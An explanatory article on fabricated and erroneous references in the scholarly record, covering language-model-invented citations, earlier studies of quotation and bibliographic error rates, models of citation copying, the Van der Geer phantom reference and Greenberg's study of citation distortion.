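# AI-Fabricated References in the Scholarly Record

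## What references do and how they go wrong

A reference is an entry in the list at the end of a scholarly paper that identifies an earlier work the authors relied on. Journals have always printed some references with mistakes. Since 2023, many authors have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help them write. These programs can produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist.

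In 2025 an open-access cancer journal published a paper on ureteroileal anastomosis, the step in urinary diversion surgery that joins the ureters to a piece of bowel. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 30 of its references as part of an audit of biomedical papers and found that 18 were to works that did not exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, all 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic, used the names of real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

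A urologist choosing between two ways of joining the ureters might read in such a paper that one of them leaks less often, with a reference number after the claim. She would assume that the people named in the reference followed patients and published the result, and that she could find the publication and check how many patients there were. For 18 of those 30 references she would be wrong on every point, and nothing on the page would warn her. Readers could find this out by looking up the references, but few look up thirty, so Topaz overstated the problem only slightly in saying that clinicians and the people who write treatment guidelines have no way of knowing that such evidence does not exist.

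The audit did not establish whether a language model wrote the 18. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, that it had shown the problem existed but had not settled the cause. The 18 could also have come from a dishonest author or a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Their tailored titles and recent dates fit what language models produce, but don't prove that a model wrote them.

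Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can predict which words are likely to follow which. Resnik and Hosseini explain in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) that the model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a position in a mathematical space where words that tend to occur together are close to each other. "Dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "dinosaur". Given a surgical topic, a model can produce a reference in the same way, by predicting a likely title, surnames and journal. Unless the model can look up documents before answering (called retrieval), nothing in this process checks the reference against a library catalogue.

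### The three jobs of a reference

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, write that references support authors' assertions, direct readers to earlier work, and give other scholars credit.

How much support a reference has to provide depends on where it appears in a paper. *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) describes what references do in each section of a medical paper. In the introduction, authors use them to show that there is a gap in knowledge worth spending money to fill. In the methods section, they cite the work that validated their questionnaire or statistical technique, and in the discussion they compare their result with earlier ones. The results section needs few references or none, except in review articles, which draw their findings from the works they cite. Resnik and Hosseini argue that references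 function as data in such articles, whereas elsewhere many of them only supply background or place a study within its field. Whether an invented reference undermines a paper's conclusion therefore depends on what it was cited for.

A reference's second job is to give sceptical readers a route to the source so they can check the claim. *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing* (Penders, 2018) describes citations as links that join studies into a web of knowledge. A reader who doubts a figure can follow the link to the study that produced it, and from there to whatever that study relied on. The names, title, volume and page numbers in the entry are there to make this possible.

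Credit also has practical consequences. Baethge and Jergas point out that the main measures of scholarly achievement are based on citations. These measures include the h-index, a score for individual researchers, and the impact factor, a score for journals.

### Kinds of error

Lin and Hung (2022), in *How to Reduce Errors and Improve Transparency by Using More Precise Citations*, distinguish "citation" from "reference", terms that many writers use interchangeably. A citation is the marker in the text that points to a source, and a reference is the full entry in the list. A wrong page number is an error in the reference, while a false claim about a source is an error in the text where the citation appears.

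A bibliographic error is a wrong author, year, page or identifier (a code that points to one publication) in a reference to a real work. A quotation error occurs when authors cite a real work for a claim that it does not support, even if they do not quote it. Baethge and Jergas use "quotation" for any claim that authors attribute to a source, while Lin and Hung use it only for an exact repetition of the source's text. A non-existent reference is a reference to a work that does not exist, whatever the cause. If a language model made it up, it is a fabricated reference, which other writers call a hallucinated, ghost or phantom citation.

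Resnik and Hosseini illustrate all three with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962.

| Kind of error | Example | Which job suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic error | The list gives the author of *Structure* as "Tomas" Kuhn and the year as 1963 | Route or credit, often only slightly |
| Quotation error | The text cites *Structure* for the claim that ethical standards matter to scientific progress, which Kuhn did not make there | Support |
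| Non-existent reference | The list contains a 1998 book by Kuhn, *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century*, which Kuhn never wrote | Support, route and credit |

Published bibliographic errors range from trivial to unfair. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined the reference lists of computing education papers and reproduce an entry for a brain-imaging study of programmers that omits Huang and Liu, the second and third of its six authors. Readers can still find the study, but Huang and Liu lose their credit. Morley, head of product at a company that sells reference-checking software, describes a worse case in the article *The fake citation landscape*. Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand, Émilie Capel and others wrote a 2017 paper on human fat cells, but a later article credits it to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur, who have published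 together on a different subject.

In a quotation error, the cited paper is real but does not bear out the claim. Baethge and Jergas take two examples from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues. In the minor error, the authors wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the major error, the authors stated that immediate memory span stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the condition. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* divides the errors more finely. Major errors include citing a source that contradicts the claim, has no bearing on it or fails to substantiate it, while minor ones include oversimplifying and misquoting. Many researchers also count secondary quotation, where authors cite a review for a finding from a study the review describes. The claim may be true,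 but the reader has to take a further step to reach the evidence, and the people who produced it go without credit.

A reference to a non-existent paper leads readers to no evidence. According to Retraction Watch, a website that reports on retracted papers, a colleague asked Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, for help finding two references from an article on bowel surgery. Waite checked the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. Such references also credit real people with work they never did. Denny and colleagues came across a reference to a non-existent 2020 paper called "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study". The reference attributes it to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, a co-author of *Testing Our Foundations*, and puts "et al." between the first name and the surname.

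In the interview with 林, Topaz contrasted such entries with the careless errors of earlier years. A reader can correct a wrong page number or a misreported finding by checking the cited article, but if the article is invented, there is no evidence to trace the claim back to.

Some entries fall between bibliographic errors and hallucinated references. Denny and colleagues found one that gives the correct title, conference and DOI (the most common kind of identifier) for a paper on AI code generation, but lists as authors three prominent scholars who did not write it. Because the paper exists, this is a bibliographic error, even though a language model probably produced it. Denny and colleagues still count the entry as hallucinated because some of its information is made up.

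### Why the kinds need separate counts

Two studies can be incomparable simply because they define "hallucinated" differently. Resnik and Hosseini reserve the word for works that do not exist. *CiteAudit* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reference-checking systems, defines a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches it on every essential field: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. Formatting slips do not count. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which describes a checking system, includes wrong page or volume numbers if a checker can confirm the mistake. A reference to a real paper with only the page number wrong can therefore count as hallucinated only under this last definition. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test of three models on questions about neurological intensive care, scored each reference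 for inaccuracy. The same scores gave very different rates for references with any inaccuracy and for works that do not exist.

Counting all reference errors together can also hide a change in one type of error. Imagine a journal in which every thousand references include 200 with a wrong detail and one to a work that does not exist. If references to non-existent works become ten times as common, the total rises from 201 to 210, an increase of less than five per cent that would look like chance. The same problem arises wherever a total combines a common, mostly harmless error with a rare, serious one.

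The errors also take different work to find. A program can compare the details of a reference with a database record, but to detect a quotation error, somebody (or a more elaborate program) has to read the cited work and check it against the claim. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, judged whether each work existed separately from whether its journal, year and authors were right. They did not judge whether it supported the passage, since that requires expert review. A low count of non-existent references is therefore no evidence that the remaining references support the claims they are cited for. An editor can correct a wrong year, but a reference to a non-existent work has no correct version, so the author must find another source or drop the claim.

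### Looking a reference up

Checking references is not a standard part of peer review, as Topaz's team noted in the audit. In peer review, a journal editor usually sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who assess its methods and conclusions and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server, such as arXiv or bioRxiv, without waiting for that assessment. An expert's knowledge can even make an invented reference harder to spot. Morley gives the example of a reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials", by T. Holder, in *Nature Communications*. The paper does not exist, but a Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related topics, so a physicist would probably not question the entry. Topaz himself used a chatbot to polish a commentary, then checked every reference and still missed an invented one until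 the journal's editor queried it.

The quickest way to check a reference is to follow its identifier. A publisher registers a DOI for each article, and the DOI leads to the article's page even if the publisher later moves it. Each record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, also has its own number, the PMID. But a working identifier doesn't prove that the reference is real. Morley found a reference to a study of thyroid nodules whose DOI opens an unrelated article, and the study itself can't be found. A real study can also appear with the wrong DOI, as happened with a trial of light treatment for sensitivity after tooth bleaching, possibly because of a typing or scanning error. Topaz and colleagues saw a model give the exact title of a published study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. A checker therefore has to compare the title in the reference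 with the title of whatever the identifier opens.

If that fails, the next step is to search for the title, preferably in several databases. PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, mostly covers biomedicine and the life sciences. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register DOIs, so it helps little with works that never had a DOI. OpenAlex, a free catalogue, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, both cover all fields. Google Scholar has the broadest coverage, including theses, reports and much else that the others miss. It also contains citation-only entries, which exist only because other papers list the work, so finding a title there does not prove that the work exists.

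None of these databases is complete. When Denny and colleagues could not find a title in Semantic Scholar, they only flagged the entry for closer inspection, since the database might lack the work or their software might have misread the title. Blog posts, code repositories and forum threads are a particular problem, and *Source or It Didn't Happen* puts references to them in a separate class for a person to examine. The records also contain errors. One computing publisher's metadata listed the author Chesñevar as "Ches nevar", although the name was correct in the printed paper.

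An entry that an automated check cannot find is therefore only an unmatched reference, and it may be real. Reporting a real work as non-existent is a false positive. Denny and colleagues called an entry hallucinated only if some of the printed information was demonstrably false, and only after repeated manual searches, with a second person going through databases, publishers' pages and the open web.

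## Hand checks of references before language models

Researchers have compared printed references with their sources since the 1970s. In 1976, F. J. Ingelfinger of the *New England Journal of Medicine* warned that the sources cited in medical writing may be misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and "occasionally even imaginary" (quoted in Mogull, 2017, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*). Dozens of studies have since measured how often authors misquote their sources, but hardly anyone counted references to sources that don't exist.

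According to Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the first study of misquotation was probably by De Lacey and colleagues, who in 1985 found quotation errors in 15 per cent of 300 references. Most later researchers used much the same method. They chose a few journals, drew a random sample of references, obtained the cited works and compared each one with the passage that cited it. The judges were usually specialists in the field. In 15 of the 28 studies that Jergas and Baethge reviewed, at least two people judged each passage independently.

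The judges classify errors as major or minor, and two of Mogull's examples show roughly how these differ. One article stated that its subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. It cited a study of rats in which kidney failure persisted after blood lead had fallen to normal. This is a major error because the source contradicts the claim. Another article stated that researchers had found no link between blood levels of retinol, a form of vitamin A, and later cancer, but the cited study had reported this only for breast cancer. This counts as a minor error, though a reader interested in lung cancer might consider it major.

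Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Only seven of the 46 studies in the 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas reported kappa, and their average was 0.73, which indicates good agreement. But in the one study that gave separate figures for major and minor errors, kappa for minor errors was only 0.26, so counts of major errors are more dependable than counts of all errors.

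### One quotation in six

In a meta-analysis, Baethge and Jergas took a weighted average of results from studies in 22 medical fields, covering 32,074 quotations printed between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of quotations are wrong and 8.0 per cent are seriously wrong. In a paper that attributes 100 claims to other works, about 17 would be wrong on average, including eight that the source doesn't really support. The total error rate includes secondary quotations wherever the original researchers counted them as errors.

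In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21 per cent of the wrong quotations to be of high importance for the paper's message, 74 per cent to be of intermediate importance and 5 per cent to be negligible.

The average is a poor guide to any particular journal. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14.1 to 20.0 per cent, but the prediction interval, where the result of another such study would probably fall, runs from 5 to 46 per cent. Part of the spread seems to come from the choice of journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals from about the same time, with error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 per cent. Two journals appeared in both studies, and their results nearly matched, at 22.8 and 20.0 per cent for one journal and 15.8 and 16.2 per cent for the other.

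A journal's prestige is a weak guide to its error rate. Baethge and Jergas found that journals with higher impact factors had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak, at –0.253, where –1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The most famous general journals do no better than the medical average. Price (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, gives the abstract of a study that found errors in 25 per cent of 250 citations. The sample came from *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and two sister journals, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’*. About half of the faulty citations were attached to claims that no outside source could support, such as comparisons between other people's methods and the citing authors' own unpublished ones. More lenient judges might have accepted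 some of these, so the figure does not show that the famous journals are worse.

Accuracy does not appear to have improved over time. Baethge and Jergas found an almost flat trend from the 1980s onwards, even though online access made sources much easier to open during these decades. However, their data cannot rule out a slow change. The confidence interval allows for the odds of an error falling by about a quarter or rising by about a fifth every ten years.

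### Why the estimate fell from 25 to 17 per cent

In 2015 the same two researchers had put the share of wrong quotations at 25.4 per cent. The later figure is lower mostly because they divided by a different total, so the drop doesn't show that authors had become more careful.

Authors often cite the same reference several times in a paper, for different claims. Suppose a paper has 100 references and cites them 156 times in all, and 25 of those citations misstate the source. The error rate is 25 per cent if the errors are divided by the number of references, and 16 per cent if they are divided by the number of citations. Most of the early studies divided by references. Mogull objects that the result is not a true percentage, since one reference can produce several errors. In an extreme case, a single reference supported 13 separate passages.

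For the 2025 analysis, Baethge and Jergas used the number of quotations as the denominator. If a study hadn't reported that number, they estimated it by multiplying the number of references by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in studies that reported both. Recalculating the 28 studies from the 2015 analysis with this method lowered their error rate from 25.4 to 17.0 per cent, almost the same as the new result.

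Mogull had made a similar correction in 2017, using a multiplier of 1.66, and arrived at 14.5 per cent. He kept only the 15 studies meant to represent a medical specialty or medicine as a whole, and left out secondary quotations where he could. Nearly two thirds of the remaining errors were major.

| Review | Studies | Errors divided by | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
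| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotations, often estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, often estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The correction probably goes too far for some studies. One team examined ophthalmology journals, reported only the first quotation of each reference, and found errors in 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. But Mogull divided the 50 errors by an estimated 332 quotations and got 15.1 per cent. The same effect may explain why the error rate in the 2025 analysis was 12.7 per cent in studies with an estimated number of quotations and 21.5 per cent in the rest. Baethge and Jergas themselves think their figure is more likely too low than too high.

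### Wrong names, pages and years

Bibliographic errors were even more common. The review *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 66 surveys of reference accuracy. In the median survey, 38 per cent of references had bibliographic errors, and the median rate of quotation errors was 20 per cent.

Most of these mistakes were small. For *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS* (2008), Mohta checked one issue of a paediatric surgery journal and found errors in 29 of the 106 references he could verify. The most common error was a wrong co-author's name, which occurred 22 times, while the year was wrong once. Vargas-Origel, Gómez-Martínez and Vargas-Nieto (2001) found errors in 29.7 per cent of references in four paediatric journals, but the rate of major errors was between 1 and 4 per cent.

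Genzinger and Wills, two Canadian librarians, tested in *Giving Credit* whether such mistakes stop a reader from finding the source. They checked 472 journal-article references in three library science journals and found 122 errors. The most common were in the article title, the issue number, the pages and the authors' names, each affecting 5 or 6 per cent of references. The librarians pasted each title into Google as printed. Nearly all the articles came up at once, and they eventually found every one. In four cases the title alone brought up the right article, but adding the misspelled surname hid it behind papers with the same misspelling.

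Bibliographic errors, unlike quotation errors, fell at some journals. Genzinger and Wills cite a study of the *Canadian Journal of Anaesthesia*, where errors dropped from 48 to 22 per cent between 1990 and 1994, probably because the editors began asking authors for the first page of every work they cited. *Improvement in the accuracy of references in the journal Emergency Medicine Australasia* compared 100 references with an earlier sample and found a significant improvement over ten years. Editors can use a first page to correct a name or a year, but it rarely shows whether the article supports a particular claim, and an author can send it without having read the rest.

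### References that nobody could find

A few surveys counted references so faulty that the checkers could not identify the source. Putterman and Lossos, in *Author, verify your references!*, found a high rate of these, 8 per cent, in two Israeli medical journals. Genzinger and Wills report that Booth, who summarised 36 surveys of medical journals in 2004, found few such "fatal flaws".

An unidentifiable reference may be a badly garbled reference to a real article, and checkers sometimes failed to find a work because they had no access to it. Mohta could not verify eight of the 114 references he checked, and most of those eight were to textbooks and other publications outside journals. Researchers studying burns journals could not retrieve four of 117 originals. Gatten (2010), in *A case study in reference list accuracy*, found that references to web pages were irretrievable far more often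 than references to journal articles. Links also decay after publication, which is known as reference rot. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Price, 2015) describes a study in which it affected one article in five.

None of these figures separates works that never existed from real works that the checkers could not reach. Many researchers also removed the doubtful cases before counting. Jergas and Baethge subtracted untraceable references from their totals, which makes sense when checking whether a source supports a claim. Genzinger and Wills used only articles that their own library system could supply and replaced 14 that it could not. Those 14 were probably real, as they came from lesser-known library and archival journals, but an invented article would have been replaced in the same way. Finding all 472 others therefore does not show how many references were invented.

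The surveys suggest that untraceable references were uncommon before language models, usually at most a few percent, and that many had an innocent explanation. They give no rate for non-existent references, and their results would look much the same whether that rate was one in a thousand or one in a million.

Larger samples would not have helped much. Even if checkers had looked up every reference in a sample of 472 and found them all, the result would still have been compatible with a fabrication rate as high as one in 160. The software audit by Topaz's team classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, or about one in 24,000, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. At that rate, a sample of 235, the median size in the 2025 meta-analysis, has about a one per cent chance of containing a fabricated reference. For 2023 alone, the audit found fabricated references in one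 paper in 2,828, as Price (2026) reports in *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis*. A hand checker would have to check every reference in nearly 2,000 papers from that year for an even chance of finding an affected paper.

The researchers who examined *Science* and *Nature* took two months to check 500 citations, Times Higher Education reports. At that pace, they would need more than 30,000 years to check 97 million. Software can look up that many references, but a lookup would not have caught the problem with the study of lead poisoning in rats, which exists but contradicts the claim it was cited to support.

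## How citation errors spread by copying

Authors often copy a reference from another paper's list instead of writing it out from the source, and they copy any mistakes with it. Hand checks could not show how common this is because they covered a few hundred references to mostly different works, and copying becomes visible only when many authors cite the same work.

In 2002 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used misprints to estimate how often citations are copied. They looked up citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless in the database of ISI, the company behind the Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly papers. They reported in *Read before you cite!* that the paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints,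 and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. People who mistype a number independently seldom make the same mistake, so most of the repeats probably came from copying.

### The copying model

Simkin and Roychowdhury model the citations to a paper as arriving one at a time. Each new citer finds the paper in an earlier paper's reference list. The citer takes the details from the original paper with probability R and otherwise copies the entry from the list. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M.

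Suppose the paper has N citations so far, and T of them contain a misprint. The next citation can go wrong in two ways. The citer may make a fresh misprint, which has probability M. Or the citer may faithfully copy an entry that is already wrong. For that to happen, the citer has to copy (probability 1 − R), add no new misprint (probability 1 − M) and have picked a list with a misprinted entry (probability T/N). The chance that the next citation contains a misprint is therefore

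M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

After many citations, the misprinted share T/N settles at a steady level. At that level, each new citation is as likely to be misprinted as the ones before it, so T/N equals the expression above. Solving for T/N gives

T/N = M / (R + M − MR)

The number of different misprints, D, grows only when somebody makes a fresh one, so D = N × M. This means that M is simply D/N, or 45/4,300, about one per cent. Substituting D/N for M and solving for R gives

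R = D/T × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, D/T is 45/196, or 0.23, and the second factor is 4,104/4,255, or 0.96. Their product is about 0.22, so on this estimate roughly one citer in five took the reference from the original and the other four copied it.

Simkin and Roychowdhury give a shorter argument in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. Dividing 196 by 45 shows that each original misprint appears about 4.4 times on average, once when it is made and 3.4 times when it is copied. People who copy an entry don't know whether it is correct, so they should copy correct entries just as often. About 3.4 authors therefore copied for every one who went to the original, so the share who went to the original is 1 in 4.4, or 0.23. This differs from 0.22 because copiers sometimes add new misprints.

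The model also accounts for the misprint that occurred 78 times. An error that is already in many reference lists is more likely to be copied again, so a few errors become very common while most appear only once or twice.

The formula assumes that the misprinted share has levelled off. The first entry anyone could copy was correct, so the share starts at zero and takes a long time to rise. Allowing for this lowers R to 0.17. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the analysis to twelve well-known papers and found values from 0.11 to 0.58 with the basic formula. They then simulated the process a million times for each paper. Assuming that R was the same for all twelve, they arrived at a best estimate of 0.18, with a 95 per cent probability that R was below 0.34.

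### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

The engineers' abstract put the share of citers who had read the paper at about 20 per cent, but a footnote defines a "reader" as anyone who consulted a trusted source, such as the original or a well-used database, when writing the reference. This definition includes an author who pastes the details from a database without opening the paper, but excludes one who studies the paper and then copies the entry from a colleague's list. Most people nevertheless heard of the work as a finding about reading. Following the abstract, Muir (2002) reported in *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, published in *New Scientist*, that most scientists do not bother to read the original.

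In *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the writer objected that he had often read a paper on one day and looked up its details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying an entry took about as much effort as writing it out from the original, so an author who had the original had little reason to copy. They added that an author who used a faulty entry to find the paper would probably have noticed the fault. The first reply assumes that authors have the paper in front of them when they compile the list, which the blogger denied. The second does not apply to authors who already had the paper. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that their inference "cannot be rigorously proved" and defend it as the simplest explanation.

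R is therefore better evidence of how authors compile reference lists than of what they read. The difference hardly matters for the spread of errors, since an author who knows a paper well can copy a wrong page number as easily as one who has not read it.

Other critics doubted that the repeated misprints were copies. Some slips are more likely than others, so two authors might make the same one by chance. The 2002 paper put the odds of this at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number. That is far too low, because there are only 36 ways to get one digit of such a number wrong. In a later and better reply, Simkin and Roychowdhury counted more than fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If each had a one in fifty chance, the most common should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, not 78.

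A database fault would be harder to rule out, because it could repeat the same error many times without any author copying it. In *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list message that borrowed the paper's title, Stegmann (2002) examined the misprint that occurred 78 times, which gave the page as 118 instead of 1181. He opened five of the citing papers and found that three had printed the correct page, so the error in those three cases had arisen in the database. Simkin and Roychowdhury then checked 88 supposed misprints against the printed articles and found that 16, or 18 per cent, were correct in print. They treated this as tolerable noise. The figure is consistent with Doyle's report, in *accuracy of Thomson data*, that the American Physical Society had found error rates of 17 to 25 per cent in ISI's data for its own and other journals.

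Some repeats also came from authors reusing their own reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury found 39 repeated misprints in papers that shared an author with an earlier paper containing the same error. Each of these problems raises the estimate, but none brings it near 1:

| Treatment of the 196 misprints | Different misprints | All misprints | R, estimated as D/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first counted | 45 | 196 | 0.23 |
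| Leaving out repeats by papers with a shared author | 45 | 157 | 0.29 |
| Counting authors who repeated their own misprint as readers | 56 | 196 | 0.29 |
| Leaving out page "118" altogether | 44 | 118 | 0.37 |

The last row is a harsh test, since two of Stegmann's five papers actually printed the wrong page. According to a newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003), a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought the 20 per cent estimate was too low and suggested 50, which would still mean that authors had copied half of their references.

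A commenter on Slashdot's *Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite* pointed out that careful authors probably both read more and mistype less, so careless authors would be over-represented among those who make misprints. This is probably true, but the estimate depends on how often later authors copy a misprint, not on who first made it. The objection would hold only if authors copied more often from careless papers than from careful ones.

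The choice of papers is a more serious limit. Misprints are rare, so only papers with hundreds or thousands of citations have enough of them to study. All twelve were physics papers published between 1969 and 1989. An author is more likely to come across an obscure paper directly than through somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated that about four of the ten people who cite a paper with ten citations would have consulted it, and that the average for papers in the journal *Physical Review D* would be about 33 per cent. But they assumed that R is 0.2 for obscure papers too, which nobody had measured.

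One of their own mistakes provides a rough check. They had once described a dataset of citations to *Physical Review D* as covering more than 24,000 papers, but it covered 18,560. The other 5,735 were misprinted references that the database had listed as separate works. These misprints appeared 17,382 times, or about three times each. That is less copying than for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, but the data cover a whole journal over twenty years.

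Older studies had found authors copying references from a known source. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe one by Broadus, who found that a well-known book misquoted the title of an article. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 34 (23 per cent) repeated the wrong title. Others may have copied the reference from another paper that had it right, so the figure is a minimum. Copying has continued since the move to electronic databases. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of references in computer science, found one erroneous title, "Aug-Mix", in 16 papers at three major artificial intelligence conferences.

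### A formatting example that became a reference

All of these errors began with a real paper, but hundreds of papers also list in their references one that never existed, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton.

Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics at Leiden University, came across the reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. He noticed it because he once had a colleague called John van de Geer. According to the reference, the article appeared in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Kroonenberg could find only a journal with a slightly different name, whose first issue came out in 2002. Elsevier had made up the entry to show authors how to format a reference.

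*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that on 24 October 2017 the Web of Science contained 398 papers citing the made-up article. Nearly 90 per cent were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those conference papers had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series for which conference organisers select the papers. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, tried to open the 20 most cited of the 398 papers and could access 12. In nine of the 12, the made-up article was the first or last entry in the reference list.

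This made her suspect that the authors had never added it. She found the likely explanation on the website of a renewable energy conference, which offered a template for submissions. The template's reference section contained the Van der Geer entry as a model for authors to type over. Some had probably kept it in view while formatting their own references and then forgotten to delete it, and others may not have understood the English instructions. Two of the papers had also kept the template's sample references for a book and a book chapter. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* reports that several of the citing authors, when asked, said it was a mistake. One requested a correction, and the publisher agreed.

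Leftover text does not explain every case. In eight of the 12 papers, the authors cited the made-up article to support a specific statement unrelated to writing. Harzing suspects that numbered references were partly to blame, perhaps along with a bug in typesetting software. If the template's entry stays at the top of the list, a citation numbered 1 in the text will point to it instead of the intended source. Readers see only the number in the text, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

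Harzing also noted that fewer than 0.5 per cent of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the reference. But about 40 of the citing papers had appeared in well-established journals, where she would have expected an editor to notice it.

The story was widely reported, but the citations continued. Harzing (2019) found in *The phantom reference strikes again* that the Web of Science count had passed 500 by 2019. Conference citations had fallen because Elsevier had closed the two Procedia series that produced most of them, but another 19 journal articles had cited the reference in 2018 and 2019. Of the 11 she could open, eight used the reference to support an unrelated statement. Google Scholar, which has broader coverage, listed 1,180 citations on 11 November 2020, according to a book blog at Rutgers (2020). Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* reports that the phantom article's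 DOI led only to a "not found" page.

The Van der Geer reference spread differently from the misprints in Simkin and Roychowdhury's model. Most authors seem to have copied it from the same few templates rather than from one another's papers. The model cannot be used to distinguish these two routes, since both repeat the same error many times.

### How repeated citing changes a claim

A paper's findings can also change as authors repeat them. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article described a case from research on music software. An influential doctoral thesis cited an unpublished 1999 poster as if it were a paper, and hundreds of later authors did the same. They misspelled the name of David Perrott, one of the poster's authors, in several ways and gave a key duration from the poster as anything from 50 to 450 milliseconds.

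*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used software to compare 13 million pairs of sentences and measure how faithfully authors report earlier findings. When one paper had reported a finding inaccurately, later papers that cited both it and the original strayed even further from the original claim. Learning how a particular belief becomes accepted requires tracing a single claim from paper to paper, because an average over millions of pairs cannot show this.

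Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, traced how papers cited a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) covers all 242 English-language papers he found in PubMed that addressed the claim. He classified each of the 675 citations linking them as supportive, neutral or critical.

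Only ten of the papers at the centre of his analysis contained experimental data on whether the claim was true. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The other seven had five affected fibres or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the imbalance.

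Most authors cited reviews instead of the experiments. To measure the effect, Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains a reader could follow from one paper to the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiplied so quickly because a new paper that cites a review adds a path for every chain already leading out of that review. Support was concentrated in a few reviews. One lay on 63 per cent of the paths, and four by one research group, none of which contained new data on the claim, lay on 95 per cent.

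Some authors also misreported what their sources had found. One study had detected no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim. Other researchers had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited them and stated as fact that the deposits come first. Greenberg found 37 citations in support of this point, nine of them to papers that did not mention timing.

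Greenberg did no experiments, so his analysis does not show that the claim is false. Deciding whether a sentence supports a claim also takes judgement, and a second researcher checked only 17 per cent of the papers. To test how much the one-sided citing mattered, he simulated a version of the literature in which authors who cited supportive results also cited the critical ones available at the time. In that version, a ranking method similar to the one search engines use for web pages placed five of the six critical papers among the authorities.

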